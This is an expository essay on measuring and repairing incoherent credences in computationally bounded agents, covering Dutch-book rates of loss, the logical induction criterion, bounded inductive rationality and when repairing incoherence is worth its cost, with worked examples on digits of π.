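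Another response uses an idea of the statistician I. J. Good and hides the mathematics from the agent. If a square's corners lie on a circle, a random point inside the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. An assistant who knows this draws random points and tells the agent only how many landed in a certain region. The agent can treat the unknown proportion as an ordinary quantity and learn about it coherently. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, the assistant draws $10^{16}$ points, after which the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that the proportion lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant can then infer that the sixth decimal of π is 2. This works only while the agent doesn't know what it is estimating, and for most mathematical questions it is not obvious which facts to hide.

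Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. Their rate of loss can't distinguish small errors from large ones here. If the true digit is 7 and the agent sells a bet on 7 for 0.99, it is certain to lose 0.01, which is also the most it can lose. Its rate of loss is therefore 100 percent, the same as if it had sold the bet for 0.1, and drops to zero only if its credence is exactly 1. So they divide the loss by the stake instead, which gives the distance between the credence and the truth, 0.01 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

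An agent can lower this score by calculating. Suppose it considers every value of the proportion 2/π equally likely at first, so its estimate is 0.5. The true value is about 0.637, so its score is 0.137. It then simulates random points and applies Bayes' rule as if the proportion were an unknown chance. After 100 points its estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and after 10,000 points by about 0.005. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the score almost surely converges to zero. The agent can therefore learn from its own computations without first becoming coherent.

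Measurement is difficult because we need the true answer to calculate the score. We can score an agent's credences about the sixth decimal of π, but not about decimal place $10^{100}$. Agents may have the same trouble with their own credences. Someone who knows only the first five decimals of π cannot tell whether 0.63662 is a good price for a bet that the random point lands in the square. She knows that her credence should be 2/π, but not whether its fifth decimal is 1 or 2.

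### What the adversary has to compute

The adversary can face the same 3-SAT problem that makes coherence hard to check. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.995 in each of the 100 clauses of a 3-SAT problem. An adversary can sell it a bet on each clause that pays 1 if the clause is true, for a total of 99.50. If some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses, the adversary may have to pay out 100 and lose 0.50. If no assignment does, the agent loses at least one bet, so the adversary pays out at most 99 and gains at least 0.50. The adversary can easily think of this trade, but it has to solve the 3-SAT problem to know whether the trade is a Dutch book. The agent would have to solve the same problem to know whether the trade was safe.

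Purchases are much easier to exploit than betting odds. A linear program can compute the total money pump using only the table of what each bundle would have cost. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible situation, and there may be far too many to check. Some problems about purchases, such as finding the Houtman-Maks index, are NP-hard, but an adversary can take the money without solving them.

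Statements of arithmetic are harder still, because no computer program can decide, for every such statement, whether it is provable. An adversary that could always tell which theorems an agent had underpriced therefore could not be a computer program. Satisfying the laws of probability also takes computation, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, so we cannot expect an agent with limited computing power to obey them.

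### An adversary that cannot compute the digit

Suppose we limit the adversary to what it could work out itself. The table below compares the largest-stake rate for an adversary that knows the digit of π with the rate for one that knows only that exactly one of the ten digits is correct.

| Agent's credences | Adversary knows the digit | Adversary does not know the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each digit | 1.8 | 0 |
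| 0.2 in each digit | 2.6 | 1 |
| 1 in a wrong digit, 0 in the others | 2 | 0 |

The limited adversary cannot be sure of taking anything from the sensible agent, but it can still exploit the agent whose credences sum to 2 by selling it all ten bets for 2 and paying out 1. We want this distinction because the first agent is only ignorant, while the second has overlooked something it could easily have noticed.

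The last row is less satisfactory because the limited adversary cannot be sure of a gain from an agent that is certain of a wrong digit. As far as the adversary knows, the agent might be right. The adversary needs many questions to exploit unfounded certainty. If the agent guesses at a thousand different digits and is certain each time, the adversary can sell it a thousand bets for 1 each and will probably pay out only about 100 in total.

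### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns the idea of a limited adversary with many questions into a precise criterion. It treats an agent's credences as prices in a market that opens every day, forever. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the agent must buy and sell shares at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more statements. By day $n$, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

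The adversaries are *traders*, programs that see the prices up to the current day and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. It may hold shares in statements that are still undecided, so its wealth depends on how they turn out. Let $V_n(w)$ be the value of all its trades up to day $n$ if the statements have the truth values $w$, where $w$ can be any assignment that fits what the process of deduction has established by then. The trader *exploits* the agent if

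$$\inf_{n,\,w} V_n(w) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,\,w} V_n(w) = \infty.$$

A trader exploits an agent if the trader's possible losses are limited but possible gains are not. An agent satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day $t$, the trader has risked about $t/2$ by then, and every further share brings a guaranteed profit of 0.50. The trader therefore exploits the agent. A trader can also profit without learning which statements are true. Suppose deduction shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either. Ten shares in each, at prices of 0.20 and 0.30, cost 5 and are worth at least 10.

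Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of late digits of π, a logical inductor's credence that the next one is a 7 approaches 0.1. If the price stayed at 0.08, a trader could buy shares in one digit after another. A thousand shares would cost 80, and about 100 of them would pay out 1 each. The trader could limit its risk by waiting for earlier digits to be settled before buying more. At a price of 0.1 this strategy earns nothing, and a trader could profit only by predicting which digits are more likely to be 7s.

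Other guarantees have similar proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Eventually, a logical inductor's credences on day $n$ in the three outputs for input $n$ sum to almost 1, even if running the program on that input would take a million times as long as the inductor has run. Its credence in every statement converges to a fixed value, and these limiting credences obey the laws of probability.

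Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits each one's budget and merges them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day $n$ only the first $n$ traders take part. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ that day, whatever the truth turns out to be. Its total gain over all days therefore never exceeds 1. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the merged trader could too, so none can.

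Such prices exist only because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Consider the statement "Today's price of this statement is below 0.50." A trader that bought it below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above would make money every time. But a trader that must move gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price, and the algorithm can choose a price close to that one.

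### Why the criterion gives no score on a given day

A logical inductor can have terrible credences on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an agent's credences on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the criterion. For example, if we set all its credences to 0 on day 23, traders can make only a limited profit that day, and exploitation requires unlimited profits. A logical inductor could therefore start with any finite sequence of credences, however incoherent.

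For example, on day 17 a logical inductor might have a credence of 0.12 that two statements are both true, but a credence of 0.01 in one of them. An adversary could buy a bet on the single statement for 0.01, sell a bet on both for 0.12 and gain at least 0.11. The largest-stake rate would reflect this immediately, but such opportunities violate the criterion only if they keep recurring.

We also cannot calculate, in general, how long we have to wait for good credences. Suppose a program could take any statement and any level below 1, and give us a deadline after which a logical inductor's credence in the statement would stay above that level if the statement was a theorem. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a level and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the credence was still below that level.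 One search would always succeed, because the credence in an unprovable statement does not approach 1. But no program can decide provability, so no program can calculate the deadlines. For similar reasons, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs as something the theory still lacks.

An agent's track record can be misleading too. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine questions that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π settles every question in a block. An agent that cannot predict the digit should assign each answer a credence of 0.5. In the middle of a huge block, it will have assigned 0.5 to a long series of statements that were nearly all true, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it was badly calibrated.

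To measure the loss on a particular day, we have to fix the adversary's list of strategies and limit its time and stakes. These choices are partly arbitrary. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that even the limit of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. With a stricter limit on the traders, an agent can meet the criterion with less computation but may miss more patterns.

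The arbitrage metric for language-model forecasters already works roughly like this, because its adversary looks only at small groups of questions with known logical relations. Such a score is a lower bound on what a more capable adversary could take from the agent. We can compare two agents' scores only if both faced the same adversary.

### Testing promises instead of prices

A bounded agent also has to choose between options, and it may never post any prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a criterion for such agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. The agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses about which option to take and how much reward it will bring. Roughly, the agent is rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

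Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a new distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis is that the agent should choose the ticket because it will earn 20 cents on average. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average, so it should learn to take the 15 cents. It can learn this without knowing any digit in advance, and without an adversary. Nor does it need to test often, since it can test a hypothesis infinitely many times while doing so more and more rarely. But this criterion also concerns an endless series of decisions, so it doesn't measure how irrational an agent has been after the first hundred.

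Oesterheld and colleagues designed the theory partly for situations in which other agents predict what the agent will do. Assuming that the agent knows every logical consequence of its situation, including the consequences of descriptions of itself, can lead to contradictions. For games between agents that meet their criterion, they prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies the players can settle on. There are usually many, so knowing that two agents are rational in this sense may not be enough to predict how they will treat each other.

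### Answering new questions while incoherent

An agent may know that its credences are incoherent and still have to answer a new question before it can repair them. In their 1999 paper, Schervish and colleagues work out which answers leave the adversary's rate of profit, its sure gain divided by the money it puts at risk, no higher than before. Suppose exactly one of $n$ events will happen, and the agent's credences in them, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, have a sum $s$ below 1. The agent now has to set a price for a contract that pays $x_i$ if event $i$ happens, where $x_1$ is the smallest payment and $x_n$ the largest. If $\mu = \sum_i p_i x_i$, the rate of profit does not rise exactly when

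$$\mu + (1-s)\,x_1 \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; \mu + (1-s)\,x_n.$$

The agent has left a probability of $1-s$ unassigned, and the permitted prices are the averages it could get by distributing this probability among the events.

Suppose the agent believes that a calculation will take one, two or three hours, and has a credence of 0.3 in each. The credences sum to 0.9, so an adversary can buy all three bets for that amount and collect 1, a rate of profit of 11.1 percent. The agent must then price a contract that pays 1 for every hour the calculation takes. Here $\mu$ is 1.8, so the price should be between 1.9 and 2.1.

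If the agent uses 1.8 itself, it becomes more exploitable. The adversary buys the contract for 1.8, two bets on one hour for a total of 0.6, and one bet on two hours for 0.3. It pays 2.7 and receives 3 however long the calculation takes. The contract always pays at least 1, so the adversary risks only 1.7, and its rate of profit rises to 17.6 percent.

Rescaling the agent's credences to $p_i/s$, so that they sum to 1, shows why prices in the permitted range are safe. By these probabilities, a bet on event $i$ costs $p_i$ and is worth $p_i/s$, so its expected return is $(1-s)/s$, the rate of profit the adversary already had. The new contract is worth $\mu/s$, and if its price is in the permitted range, neither buying nor selling it has a higher expected return on the money at risk. No combination of bets can be certain to earn more than its expected return, so the new contract doesn't help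 the adversary.

The permitted range also explains why Bayes' rule, the usual formula for conditional probability, never raises the rate of profit, as mentioned earlier. Suppose there are three events, and the agent has to price a bet on event 2 that both sides cancel if event 1 happens. If the price is $b$, the bet is worth $b$, 1 or 0, depending on the event, and the condition becomes

$$p_2 \;\le\; (1-p_1)\,b \;\le\; p_2 + (1-s).$$

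According to Bayes' rule, $b = p_2/(p_2+p_3)$. Because $1-p_1$ equals $p_2+p_3+(1-s)$, we get

$$(1-p_1)\,b = p_2 + (1-s)\,b,$$

which is always within the limits because $b$ is between 0 and 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar result for the rate of loss, which also covers credences that sum to more than 1. As they put it, "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!"

These results show how an agent can avoid making its incoherence worse, but the agent may also have time to think before it learns anything new about the world. De Bona and Staffel model this as learning a tautology. A coherent agent would leave its credences as they were. An incoherent agent avoids adding to its sure loss, measured by the largest-stake rate, only if it plans to move to the nearest coherent credences, or to one of the nearest sets if there is a tie. They also note that an adversary can exploit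 an agent's plans for revising its credences only if the adversary knows those plans.

### When repair is worth the cost

Repairing an incoherence makes sense only if the loss the agent avoids outweighs the time and effort the repair takes. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces later work on limited agents partly to this distinction.

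Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in one statement and 0.6 in another, and has not noticed that they are logically equivalent. With stakes of $100, an adversary can buy a bet on the first statement from the agent for $50, sell the agent a bet on the second for $60, and keep the $10 difference. The agent could discover the equivalence with $3 of computing time, and would then use the correct credence of 0.55 for both.

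| Situation | Expected loss without repair |
|---|---|
| One adversary, who is certain to notice | $10.00 |
| One adversary, with a 20 percent chance of noticing | $2.00 |
| Ten such adversaries | $20.00 |
| No adversary, but ten random offers for each bet | $2.50 |

The last row assumes that the agent owns the bets and that the offers are spread evenly between $0 and $100, as in the earlier calculation for mispriced lotteries. The repair is worth paying $3 for only in the first and third situations. In the third, the expected loss falls to about $9 if the agent stops trading after its first loss, but the repair is still worthwhile. The agent's credences are the same in all four rows, so we cannot tell from a measure of its incoherence whether it should repair them.

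In the example with π, the exploitable loss is an even worse guide to how much the agent should spend on computing. Suppose someone offers it a ticket for $2 that pays $10 if the digit is a 7. With a credence of 0.1 that it is, the agent declines. If the agent could compute the digit, it would have a one-in-ten chance of finding a 7, buying the ticket and gaining $8. Computing the digit is therefore worth at most 80 cents for this offer, but an adversary that knew the digit could take $9 from the agent at the same stake.

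The agent can also protect itself by paying attention to who wants to trade. Suppose it thinks that half of the people who might ask for a bet know the digit and the other half choose one at random. If someone asks to buy a bet on 7, the probability that the digit is a 7 rises to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55,$$

so the agent should no longer sell the bet for 0.1. In de Finetti's game it has to, because it has already announced its price. Part of the 0.9 that the all-knowing adversary can extract therefore comes from the rules of the game, which prevent the agent from learning from the adversary's offer.

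Deciding whether to repair an incoherence also takes computation, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot choose what to think about, and leave this as an open problem. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* evaluates whole programs instead of individual thoughts. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the agent's environment. By this standard, an agent that gives each digit a credence of 0.1 and spends its computing time on something more useful could be doing as well as its machine allows.
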